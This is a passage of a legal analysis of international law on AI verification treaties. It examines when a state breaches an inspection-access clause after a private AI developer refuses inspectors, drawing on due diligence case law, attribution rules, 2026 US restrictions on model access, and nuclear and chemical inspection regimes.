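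The opinion is not binding, but it has considerable political support. In 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution backing it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, voted against the resolution. Its representative objected to what she called inappropriate political demands about fossil fuels, so the vote is weak evidence of the US government's view of due diligence in general.

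### What a court would ask about the data centre

Courts have no agreed checklist for diligence, but they repeatedly consider what the state knew or should have known, its capacity to influence the private actor, the seriousness of the risk, the measures available, and how vigilantly the state enforced its own rules. Suppose the treaty in the example requires each party to "take all measures necessary to ensure access" to data centres. The state has only the developer's memorandum, and the developer has turned the inspectors away.

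In the Bosnian case, the ICJ held that the duty to act arises once a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. The state may argue that it did not know the developer would refuse, because the memorandum expressed a willingness to receive inspectors. But it knew that access depended on the developer's consent, and it should have realised that a company might withdraw consent once inspectors asked to see valuable hardware. After the refusal, the state certainly knows of the problem, and its inaction becomes harder to excuse each day.

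The state's capacity to act depends heavily on which period the court examines. Before the refusal, the state could do a great deal, because the building was on its territory, the company was subject to its laws, and parliament had time to pass a statute. Once the inspectors have arrived, the government may be able to do little except call the company's executives. A court that looked only at the day of the refusal might find that the state had done its best. The Alabama award suggests that the court should also look at the earlier period, when the state could have given itself the powers it later lacked.

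Some states have less capacity than others. A small country might host a large data centre but employ nobody who understands the equipment. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, argued that courts should take each state's abilities into account, without making the standard completely relative, and raised the role of international cooperation where a state cannot manage alone. A small state that had asked the inspectorate for help with its inspection law would therefore have a stronger case than one that had only cited its lack of resources. But the Seabed Chamber held that the general rules on sponsorship apply equally to developing states, partly because companies might otherwise seek out sponsors "of convenience" with weak controls. AI companies could likewise choose to put their data centres in states with weak controls.

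The seriousness of the risk depends mostly on what the site is for. If the data centre is one of the few able to train a model that the treaty restricts, the state should have made access there a priority before any visit. A refusal may then make access more urgent, because it gives the developer time to delete records. But it does not prove that the developer is hiding a violation, since a company worried about trade secrets would also refuse.

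Before the refusal, the state could have passed an inspection statute, made access a condition of a licence, or set managed access rules that made trade secrets less of an obstacle. After the refusal, it could seek a court order if its law allows one, introduce emergency legislation, or offer the inspectorate other evidence, such as records that officials already hold. Under the reasoning in the Bosnian case, the state cannot excuse itself for trying none of these measures by arguing that they would all have failed.

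Vigilance would matter most if the state had a statute. Following Pulp Mills, a court would ask whether officials had checked that the developer was ready for a visit and had penalised earlier refusals. In the example, the state had no rule to enforce, but it could at least have tested the memorandum with a trial visit. It could now pass a proper law so that the next inspection succeeds.

The state in the example would probably be in breach even under the diligence view, because it had time to legislate and chose to rely on a company's goodwill. The more careful state, whose police got the inspectors in eight hours late, is in breach under the strict view but probably not under the diligence view.

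It is less clear when the careless state's breach began. In the Bosnian case the court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs, which suggests that a state without an inspection law is not in breach until an inspection fails. But the Pulp Mills judgment and the Seabed opinion treat adopting appropriate rules as part of the duty. If so, the other parties could complain once the state had had a reasonable time to pass an inspection law. This second reading seems better for an access clause, because the other parties need to know in advance that inspections will work.

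### What the International Law Commission has still to settle

The ILC added due diligence to its programme as a separate topic in May 2025 and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, to lead the work (International Law Commission, 2026). Her first report (A/CN.4/792), dated 4 March 2026, is introductory. It reviews material going back to the late nineteenth century, identifies questions for the Commission, and discusses what form the final product of the work might take, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*.

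Members debated the report in Geneva from 30 June to 6 July, and Ridings summed up the next day, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The Commission sent draft provisions on several other topics to its drafting committee that session, but none on due diligence. Its 2026 annual report includes a chapter on the debate, and the General Assembly's legal committee began discussing the Commission's work on 26 October. The Commission has not yet produced an agreed statement of what diligence requires.

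The most basic open question is whether diligence is a separate duty or only a standard for judging how well a state has performed some other duty. In the description of a lecture, Ridings asked whether "the Court" had made it possible to recognize a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or had confined diligence to its role as a standard. Besson (2023), in *Due diligence in international law*, discusses the general standard separately from the diligence obligations found in particular areas of law. Oyarzábal, who is also a member of the Commission, agreed with Ridings that it was too early to take a firm position on the related question of whether diligence belongs among the rules that set out what states must do or among the rules on responsibility for breaking them. He added that most states in the climate proceedings had linked diligence in some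 way to the first set of rules.

This dispute probably makes little difference to AI inspections, because inspectors would need an access clause either way. If diligence is only a standard for judging how a state carries out an existing duty, a state that never promised access owes no effort to provide it. If diligence is a free-standing duty, a state might have to stop AI companies on its territory from seriously harming other countries, whatever treaties it has joined. But that duty would not necessarily require the state to admit foreign inspectors, since it could supervise the companies through its own officials.

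A bigger problem for the diligence view is that its case law may not apply in other fields. Pulp Mills, the Seabed opinion and the climate opinion all concern the environment. Oyarzábal warned the Commission against treating environmental law as a template for other fields, because some of its rules may not transfer without distortion. A study group of the International Law Association had already set out to examine whether standards of conduct were similar across fields (French and Stephens, 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). According to Oyarzábal, the group ended because it had no workable method of comparing them.

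Human rights law is not much clearer. *Mapping out due diligence in regional human rights law* explains that states do not have to prevent every abuse but cannot do nothing while private actors commit them. The article notes that regional and international human rights law has not systematically spelled out what diligence requires between those two points. Nobody has much experience applying the standard to arms control inspections, where a delay of a few hours can matter and the other parties may suspect the state of wanting the inspection to fail.

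Oyarzábal also suggested a way to narrow the gap between effort and result. If a treaty specifies exactly what diligence requires, a court can treat those steps as the result the state must achieve. An AI treaty might require each party to pass an inspection statute within a year, train officials to accompany inspectors, and apply for a warrant within two hours of a refusal. The state would not have to guarantee that every inspection succeeded, but it could not defend itself by vaguely claiming that it tried hard. This approach seems promising for negotiators who cannot agree on a guarantee of access.

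### When verification fails and nobody is at fault

Critics of the diligence view worry that it allows verification to fail without any state breaching the treaty. Suppose a state has an excellent inspection statute, and its police arrive with a warrant within an hour of the refusal. Before they arrive, the developer's staff erase the records of a large training run. The state prosecutes them, but the inspectors leave without knowing whether the developer trained a prohibited model. The state acted diligently, and the developer is not a party to the treaty, so under this view neither has breached it.

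A failed inspection is worse than the equivalent failure in environmental law because the other parties lose the information they needed to trust the state at all. When a diligent state fails to prevent some pollution, they can often measure it and still know that the state is trying. A government that secretly welcomed a firm's refusal could also pretend to oppose it by sending stern letters and applying slowly to a court, and other governments would struggle to prove that it was insincere.

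Defenders of the diligence view can answer part of this by pointing to how courts handle evidence. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory makes it hard for others to obtain direct proof, so it allowed them to rely more on inference. A court could similarly draw inferences from a government's unexplained delays. But a court case can last several years, and an AI developer could do a lot in that time.

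A better reply is that a treaty can deal with failed verification without deciding who was at fault. The IAEA's board, for example, can report a failure to verify, whoever caused it. An AI treaty could give inspectors an automatic right to a second visit, or require the developer's government to suspend work at the site until the inspectors had seen it. The other parties would care more about getting the missing information than about establishing a breach, and holding the state strictly responsible would not by itself recover the deleted records.

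That reply works only if negotiators include such a procedure. Without one, under the diligence view, the other parties can be refused access and have no breach to claim if the state acted diligently. This gap is small for physical entry, which a state with a good law can almost always enforce, and much larger for technical access.

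## The view that the firm's refusal can count as the state's own act

Under both the strict view and the diligence view, the refusal is the company's own act, and the state is judged by what it delivered (the strict view) or how hard it tried (the diligence view). A third view is that the refusal can count as the state's own act if the company is close enough to the government or follows its wishes exactly enough. The government could not then defend itself by pointing to a good inspection law or prompt police work.

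By default, international law does not treat a private party's conduct as the state's own act. In 1923 unidentified attackers in Greece killed the Italian general Enrico Tellini and several colleagues, who were setting the border between Greece and Albania for an international commission. A group of jurists consulted by the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to catch and punish the criminal, so the killing did not become Greece's act merely because it happened there.

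The ILC Articles keep this rule and set out the exceptions in Articles 4 to 11. The commission's commentary treats the list as complete, so a state is not responsible for private conduct that falls outside it unless the state has given a specific undertaking or guarantee. Supporters of the strict view would say that "shall provide access" is such a guarantee. Of the listed exceptions, only Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 could plausibly cover an AI developer.

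### State laboratories and companies with public powers

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. A government cannot avoid this by declining to call a body an organ when it acts as one. If a defence ministry runs its own AI laboratory and the director refuses to admit inspectors, the refusal is the state's own act. Under Article 7, this is true even if the minister had ordered the director to admit them, because a state is responsible for the conduct of officials who disobey instructions while acting in their official capacity.

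A state-owned laboratory may instead be a company with its own legal personality, in which case its refusal is not automatically the state's act. The commentary treats companies as generally separate from their owners, except where the corporate form is a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion. Even a company that the state created by special statute is not part of the state for that reason alone. Baetens (2021) explains that much of international law rests on a division between public and private that state-owned enterprises straddle, so it is often unclear when their acts are the state's. The exception for evasion could matter under an AI treaty, since a government might move its most sensitive training runs into a company it set up to keep inspectors out.

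Article 5 covers bodies, including private companies, that are not state organs but have legal authority to exercise governmental power. The commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Arrests by its guards count as acts of the state, but ticket sales by its clerks do not. The commentary calls this a narrow category because national law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority.

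A private AI developer that refuses entry to its own building is normally relying on its rights as an owner or tenant, which is closer to ordinary commercial activity than to an exercise of governmental authority. But if a statute made developers responsible for checking inspectors' credentials and admitting them on the state's behalf, a developer that abused this power to keep inspectors out would arguably be exercising governmental authority. Under Article 7, the state could not then avoid responsibility by arguing that the company had exceeded its powers. A government that hands its verification duties to the industry to save money might therefore become responsible for more of what the industry does.

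### The effective control test

Most arguments about private AI firms will depend on Article 8, which attributes the conduct of a person or group to a state if they were "in fact" following the state's instructions, or if the state was directing or controlling them. "Control" has been difficult to interpret, and the ICJ interpreted it strictly in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States.

The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that everything the contras did was an American act. The court held the United States responsible for its own support but refused to attribute all the contras' conduct to the United States. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the contras broke the law. Heavy subsidies and general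 control over a force that depended heavily on American help were not enough.

The ICJ applied the same test in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide (Cassese, 2007, *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*). Serbia's links to the Bosnian Serb forces gave it a duty to try to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, but the court did not attribute the killings to Serbia because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia instructed the killers or effectively controlled that operation. The court also found that the Bosnian Serb forces were not so completely dependent on Serbia that they should count as a state organ despite their lack of official status.

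In the Tadić appeal of 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test. It held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, meaning that the state helped to plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying for them. Cassese, who had sat as a judge on that appeal, thought the ICJ was wrong to reject this test for state responsibility. A company is also organised and hierarchical, so an advocate could try to extend the test to a developer whose work a ministry helps to plan. But the Tadić judges were thinking of military units, and the ICJ's stricter test is the safer guide to how an international court would treat a firm.

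#### Why ownership and contracts are not enough

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981 to settle disputes arising from the Iranian revolution, decided many claims about state-owned companies. According to Rezaei and Fazaeli (2025), state ownership alone was not enough for the tribunal, which required proof that a company had acted on the state's instructions or under its direction. In one case, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized an American firm's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran on the basis of ownership, because nobody had shown that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal held Iran responsible in other cases, where the evidence showed that Iran had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result.

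For a state-owned AI company, the important evidence would therefore be about the decision to refuse. The refusal is probably the state's act if the ministry told its board representatives to vote against the inspection, but probably not if the managers decided by themselves to protect a new chip design, even if the state owns every share. The state may still be in breach for its own omission if it failed to use its votes to get the inspectors in.

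Like the contras, a defence contractor may get much of its money from a government. That funding does not prove that the government chose the conduct in question, and contractors do not always do what their government customers want. Avcioglu (2026) describes how Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, resisted certain military uses of its models after the Pentagon pressed for broader use. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a procurement-security risk. Anthropic sued. It would be strange to treat every decision of such a company as the government's own because it had once held government contracts.

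A state can still give an instruction through a contract. If the contract lets a ministry decide who may enter a building where the contractor does classified work, and the ministry uses that power to tell the contractor to keep the inspectors out, the contractor is carrying out the ministry's decision.

### When a government defends the refusal

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes a state's own act after the event if, and to the extent that, the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. The leading example is the later phase of the Tehran hostage crisis. On 17 November 1979, about two weeks after the militants' attack, Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. The ICJ held that such official approval, and the decision to prolong the occupation, turned the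 continuing detention into an act of the Iranian state.

The commentary distinguishes this from mere support or endorsement. Governments often approve of what their citizens do without assuming responsibility for it. If a privately owned developer refuses an inspection and a minister tells reporters that the company's concern about trade secrets is reasonable, the minister has probably only endorsed the refusal. If the minister announces that no inspector will enter the building until other countries open theirs, the government has started to use the refusal for its own policy, much as Iran used the hostages.

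The distinction will often be hard to apply, because a government that wants to please a domestic industry has good reason to sound supportive without taking responsibility. In the example of the data centre that stays shut, the state has done nothing that would satisfy Article 11. The developer is not a state organ and has no public powers, and its memorandum with the government is a promise to receive inspectors, not an instruction to refuse them. Unless evidence emerges that an official told the developer to refuse, the refusal cannot be attributed to the state, and the other parties must rely on the state's failure to legislate.

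### The American order of June 2026

In 2026 the United States government repeatedly intervened in decisions about who could use or test American models, so that year's events are more useful examples than an invented data centre. These cases concern access to models rather than entry to buildings, but verification access includes such technical access.

On 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive concerning two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company disagreed but complied. It believed officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, although the letter gave no details.

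The directive was an act of the state because it came from the Commerce Department, as the California television station KEYT reported, and a government department is a state organ under Article 4. When Anthropic withheld the models from foreigners, it was also acting on the state's instructions under Article 8. Anthropic's disagreement with the directive changes neither conclusion. If a treaty had entitled foreign testers to those models, the United States could not have described the loss of access as a private company's refusal.

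CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Under the commentary on Article 8, the question for conduct that goes beyond the state's instructions is whether it was incidental to the task or clearly outside it. Anthropic's broader shutdown looks incidental. In any case, the directive itself covered foreign testers.

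The order also followed a request. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the administration imposed the restrictions reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive was uncooperative when asked to fix the bypass. Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Either way, other developers could now see that refusing a request from Washington might lead to a binding order.

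### How the UK institute lost access

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. In April 2026 it was the only non-American government organisation to receive Anthropic's original Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Developers cooperated with it voluntarily.

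On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organisations did get access and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic did not explain why. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the company had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

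Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official defended the request to Politico, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

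Nobody named in the report publicly denied it in the early coverage. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A White House official had earlier come closest to a denial, but on a different question. After CNBC reported that developers would need government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most advanced models, the official replied that the government did not approve releases and that participation was "voluntary", according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

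The administration reversed its request in October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Reports differ on whether it had asked or ordered developers to stop sharing models, which is an important legal distinction. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story carried by the Business Times, describes a request, whereas Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House had "ordered" developers to stop. Most of the detailed accounts support "asked", and no published legal order like the one in June accompanied the September request.

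#### Anthropic's own choice or the government's

The withholding of Mythos 5.1 is the hardest event to classify, because it came before the report of the White House request. On the public evidence at the start of September, it looked like a company's own choice about who should see its product. Article 8 does not cover such a choice, even when the company acts on a guess about what its government wants, because it is not following instructions.

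Politico's report makes this less certain. If the official was right that the policy applied to every new frontier model, the White House may have asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 before the launch. Mint reported that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far" and gave that model as its example. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so either the policy had exceptions or American testers had already finished with Astra. Under Article 8, the state alleging attribution would have to show that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the government asked it to, and the evidence is not strong enough to show this.

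### Whether a request amounts to an instruction

If a developer withholds a model because the White House asked it to, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it acted on the state's "instructions".

The argument for attribution begins with the wording of Article 8, which does not mention legal compulsion. The commentary's main examples are people whom a state recruits or instigates to help it, many of them volunteers. Mačák, writing about cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards, and the commentary says that any one of them is enough. If so, it is enough that officials told OpenAI what to do and the company did it, without proof that the White House effectively controlled the company. The September request was also very specific, naming the institute and covering the very conduct that Britain would complain about.

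The circumstances made the request hard to refuse. Politico, as reported by Kommersant, thought that developers had to choose between restricting the institute and angering Trump. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because three months earlier it had lost the ability to provide its newest models to foreign customers and, in practice, to anyone.

On the other side, an instruction normally comes from someone with authority over the person who receives it. Governments often ask companies for favours, and a company that agrees may have its own reasons, such as protecting its technology or keeping a valuable customer. If every successful request turned private conduct into state conduct, the basic rule against attribution would lose much of its force. The White House had called participation in its related access arrangements voluntary. The government had also shown in June that it could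 issue a binding order when it wanted to, which suggests that a request was something less than an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes another request that month, in which officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

If a company follows a specific request because it reasonably fears the consequences of refusing, the request should probably count as an instruction. Article 8 is about what happened "in fact", and a government should not avoid responsibility by choosing polite words. A vague appeal to patriotism should not count, nor should a request to do what the company had already decided to do. The September request seems close to the first kind, but a court would want to see the messages between the officials and the companies.

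#### The request is already the state's act

The Office of the National Cyber Director is an organ of the United States, so its request is an American act under Article 4 whether or not the companies' response is one too. This makes the dispute over their response less important. Under the commentary, "administrative guidance" (non-binding advice from officials to private firms) is likewise clearly attributable to the state, and the remaining question is whether giving it broke an obligation.

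A 1988 trade case shows how that can work. Japan had urged its chipmakers not to export semiconductors below cost, but no law forbade them to. A panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, then the main world trade treaty, found that the companies had sufficient incentives to comply and that the arrangement depended essentially on government action. It treated Japan's measures as an export restriction that broke the agreement. The government's own pressure was enough for that finding, so the panel did not need to treat the chipmakers' decisions as acts of the Japanese state.

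The same reasoning would apply to an access clause. A state that promises inspectors access and then asks a company to keep them out works against its own promise. Even a clause that required only diligent efforts would not excuse the state, since asking for a refusal is the opposite of trying to prevent one.

### Why there was no breach in 2026

These events do not show that the United States broke a treaty in 2026. Attribution establishes only whose act it was, and a breach also requires an obligation, as the International Law Commission explained. No treaty required American companies to give the UK institute access to their models, or required the United States to make them do so. The institute is a British government body, not an international inspectorate, and it relied on voluntary access. British officials could complain that an ally had let them down, but they had no treaty claim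 about access.

Narayan seemed to understand how little this protected Britain. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he is confident that the institute will be able to test the latest models, but says a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If an access treaty had been in force between Britain and the United States, the June order would have been the easiest event to judge, because the United States could not have blamed Anthropic for obeying it. The September request would probably have been a breach as well. To hold the United States responsible for the silent withholding of Mythos 5.1, Britain would have had to prove that a private conversation took place between officials and Anthropic, or else argue that the United States should have made Anthropic share the model.

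Responsibility is harder to assign when the company operates abroad. Suppose an American developer runs a data centre in Britain, Britain has promised inspectors access to it, and the developer refuses because the White House asked it to. The refusal might then be an act of the United States, even though it took place in Britain. Britain would still be responsible for failing to provide access, since each state is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations. The United States would be in breach only if it had also joined the treaty and its request violated a duty it owed.

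## The view that the treaty may leave room for a private refusal

A government accused of breaking an access clause can also reply that it never promised the access the inspectors wanted. If a state agreed to open its own laboratories but promised only reasonable efforts to open private ones, it owes the inspectors only those efforts. On this view, a company can keep inspectors out of its data centre without anyone breaking the treaty, because the negotiators foresaw the refusal and agreed what the state would owe instead.

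States bargain over how much access they give. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, so the United States accepted inspections by choice. When it signed up to wider inspections in 1998, it kept the right to exclude activities of "direct national security significance". It alone decides which activities those are, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), which includes Colin Powell's letter to President George W. Bush about the deal. If American officials keep inspectors out of a weapons laboratory on this ground, there is no breach, because the IAEA accepted that right.

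That right belongs to the government, though, so a private owner cannot invoke it against a government that wants to admit the inspectors. Both the chemical and the nuclear inspection rules contain clauses that take account of private owners, but these are worded more cautiously.

### Property and searches in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention firmly promises access to declared industrial plants, but its rules for challenge inspections are weaker. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces these rules from Part X of the convention's Verification Annex.

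Under paragraph 38, the inspected state "shall provide access" within the perimeter that the state that raised the suspicion has drawn around the site. Paragraph 41 requires the inspected state to allow the greatest degree of access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" it has about property rights or searches and seizures. If it gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by "alternative means".

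Suppose a constitution forbids officials to enter private premises without a warrant, and a judge refuses to issue one, so neither the officials nor the inspectors can enter. The state has arguably allowed as much access as its constitution permits and so complied with paragraph 41, provided it then does what paragraph 42 requires. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, which stops states from using their own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, does not clearly defeat this argument. The state is relying on the treaty itself, because the drafters wrote constitutional limits into the duty to give access.

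The clause is narrower than it first looks. It covers only the state's own constitutional obligations, not a company's worry about its competitors or a parliament's failure to pass an inspection law. "Taking into account" is weaker than "subject to", which the drafters could have written if they wanted the constitution to prevail every time. "Less than full access" most naturally describes a visit with some rooms closed. A government could argue that it includes a complete refusal as the extreme case, but then "shall provide access" would require very little.

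A state may not use paragraph 41 to conceal evasion of its own duty to avoid prohibited activities. A government that hides its weapons work with the help of a friendly factory owner therefore cannot use this defence. The defence may still be available when the owner has deceived both the government and the inspectors, since a government that does not know about the work is not concealing it.

Inspectors have weaker rights in a challenge inspection, which another state requests when it suspects a violation, than on a routine visit, probably because challenge inspections can reach a wider range of sites. Routine inspections go to plants whose owners already report to the government under chemical regulations, while a challenge inspection can go to a warehouse whose owner has never heard of the convention. Governments negotiating nuclear inspections faced the same difference between sites a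 few years later, and they left a much fuller record of the argument.

### Government and private research under the Model Additional Protocol

In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme, although IAEA inspectors had been visiting the country for years. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to the ones they inspected, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) recount in the first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written mainly at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The existing agreements largely confined inspectors to particular points in declared facilities. The IAEA therefore drafted the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A committee of governments negotiated the text between July 1996 and April 1997.

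The draft extended beyond nuclear material to workshops and research groups that many governments barely regulated. In the history's second volume, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) describe a stark choice between seriously weakening the protocol and greatly expanding each state's legal control over its private sector, both of which the committee tried to avoid.

Under the protocol, a state's duty to report research depends on who is behind it. Article 2 covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel) that involves no nuclear material. If the state funds, specifically authorises or controls the work, or has someone do it on its behalf, the state "shall provide" the IAEA with a general description and the location. For all other research, the state "shall make every reasonable effort" to provide this information, and only if the work concerns uranium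 enrichment, reprocessing or certain dangerous wastes. The protocol therefore requires no report on private research into other subjects, such as reactor design.

Suppose two laboratories are studying the same enrichment method without using any uranium, one on a government grant and the other on private money. If the government-funded laboratory will not explain its work and the state reports nothing, the state has breached a firm duty. If the privately funded laboratory refuses, the state has still met its obligation as long as it made every reasonable effort to find out. This is probably the clearest example in these treaties of a private refusal that does not put the state in breach.

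For access, by contrast, Article 5 gives the state a firm duty only at locations with nuclear material, whoever owns them. The state must also provide access to most other declared locations, and to any other place where the IAEA wants to take environmental samples. But if it is "unable" to, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency's requirements, without delay, by other means. For sampling, this can include offering access to adjacent locations. For example, if a landowner will not let inspectors swab a shed, officials might take them to the stream beside it. This weaker duty applies even to government-funded research sites that hold no nuclear material.

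### Who wanted the limits, and why

Germany raised the problem at the IAEA's board in December 1995. It said that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear activities, and that most of this work needed no licence or registration. In June 1996 Japan added that governments could not usually obtain research information from companies or guarantee that it was correct. Spain argued that parts of the draft clashed with constitutional rules on private property. It wanted a strict rule for state-controlled installations and a "best efforts" rule for non-nuclear activities outside state control. Argentina asked for a reference to constitutional obligations towards individuals. Belgium went further and suggested making a state's reports "subject to its national laws".

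Other participants thought these proposals would make the protocol largely ineffective. The IAEA's Secretariat warned that Belgium's wording would let a state nullify the protocol through its own legislation. Australia, supported by the United States, France and others, argued that states could not join a treaty and then use their domestic circumstances to avoid complying with it. The United States and most other speakers also opposed moving private research into the weaker paragraph, but the chairman moved it anyway, and nobody objected at the next round.

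Britain suggested that "every reasonable effort" could address the constitutional concerns without mentioning constitutions. Mexico feared that such loose wording would create loopholes. Britain and the chairman answered that the phrase stood for a serious obligation, and the United States and others accepted it because it carried considerable weight in legal usage. The Secretariat also pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention's "alternative means" as a model, so the resemblance between the nuclear and chemical fallbacks is deliberate.

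The committee also rejected general exceptions for constitutions, legislation and sovereignty, which would have let each state decide how much it had promised. It kept only a line in the preamble about respecting "the rights of individuals". In July 1996 Germany had wanted reporting to depend on national law, but by January 1997 it was telling Algeria that most countries would have to adapt their laws to the protocol, "not the other way around". By then the chairman's draft had softened the rules for private research, so Germany had less need of a general exception.

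#### What "unable" means

The article 5 fallback depends on the word "unable". In two early drafts, it applied only if constitutional obligations prevented the state from giving access. The committee's chairman then removed that condition, and the final text does not specify a reason for the inability. A government could therefore claim to be unable whenever its law gives it no power over an owner. The drafting history offers some support for this claim, since the committee accepted Germany's argument that environmental and safety rules did not always give governments enough authority to guarantee access, and it did not want to make states regulate many unrelated private activities.

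The opposite reading also has support. The constitutional wording disappeared partly because many governments wanted fewer domestic excuses. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that states must enact whatever legislation they need to meet their reporting duties. Their conclusion concerns information, not access, but it would be strange if a state could make itself "unable" simply by never legislating.

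The most sensible reading is probably between these two. "Unable" seems to fit a state that could not reasonably be expected to have legal power over a particular shed or basement, but it fits badly if the state knew for years which buildings inspectors would want to see. Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, negotiating records are only a supplementary aid, so a court would start with the word itself and the protocol's purpose. That purpose was to avoid another Iraq, which favours a narrow reading.

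If the IAEA still considers its information inadequate after a state uses the fallback, it can request a special inspection under the original safeguards agreement, which has no such qualification. The agency's board can also still report the state.

The committee based its access rules mainly on whether a place held nuclear material, regardless of who owned it. An AI treaty that copied the protocol would need an equivalent of nuclear material, and large clusters of advanced chips are the obvious candidate. The data centre in the example would then fall under the stricter rule, while university departments and small start-ups would fall under the softer one. So the protocol is a poor precedent for letting the largest developers refuse access, though it does support more lenient treatment of everyone else.

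### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) gives governments more freedom. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party "shall address" the risks in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can amend the declaration at any time. The European Commission (2025) describes this as a choice.

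Early drafts did not offer this choice. Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that they covered AI activities by both public and private actors until the negotiators removed this wording in July 2023. The governments' positions remain confidential, so it is hard to establish who wanted the change. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, has always held that such a treaty should cover private actors.

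The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three declarations on whether parties will apply the convention's obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". The European Union will apply the obligations to private actors through its AI Act, and Norway will also apply them. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

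The convention is not yet in force. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention needs four more ratifications to reach the required five. At least three must come from Council of Europe member states, and the Union is not one.

According to an explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024), the duty to address private risks is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and "administrative and voluntary measures" may be enough. If an inspection treaty borrowed this approach, the state in the example could present its memorandum with the developer as one such measure, and the refusal alone would not put the state in breach. The state would still have to show that the memorandum dealt with the risk, which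 would be hard after the developer had ignored it.

Even here, states are mostly free to choose only how they address private actors. Stoyanova finds the two options difficult to tell apart in practice. She argues that the convention gives states a positive duty to regulate private actors, including by preventing harm. A party that declared "other appropriate measures" and then took none would breach the convention once it was in force.

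The convention is also weak evidence about inspections, because it leaves out much of what inspectors would want to see. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research on AI systems not yet available for use, which usually includes training runs in data centres.

### What the state would still owe after the refusal

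Suppose the treaty in the example combines the chemical and nuclear wording. Under this treaty, each party shall provide access to data centres, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property and searches. If a party is unable to provide access, it shall make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectorate by other means without delay. The developer has refused access, and the state has no inspection statute.

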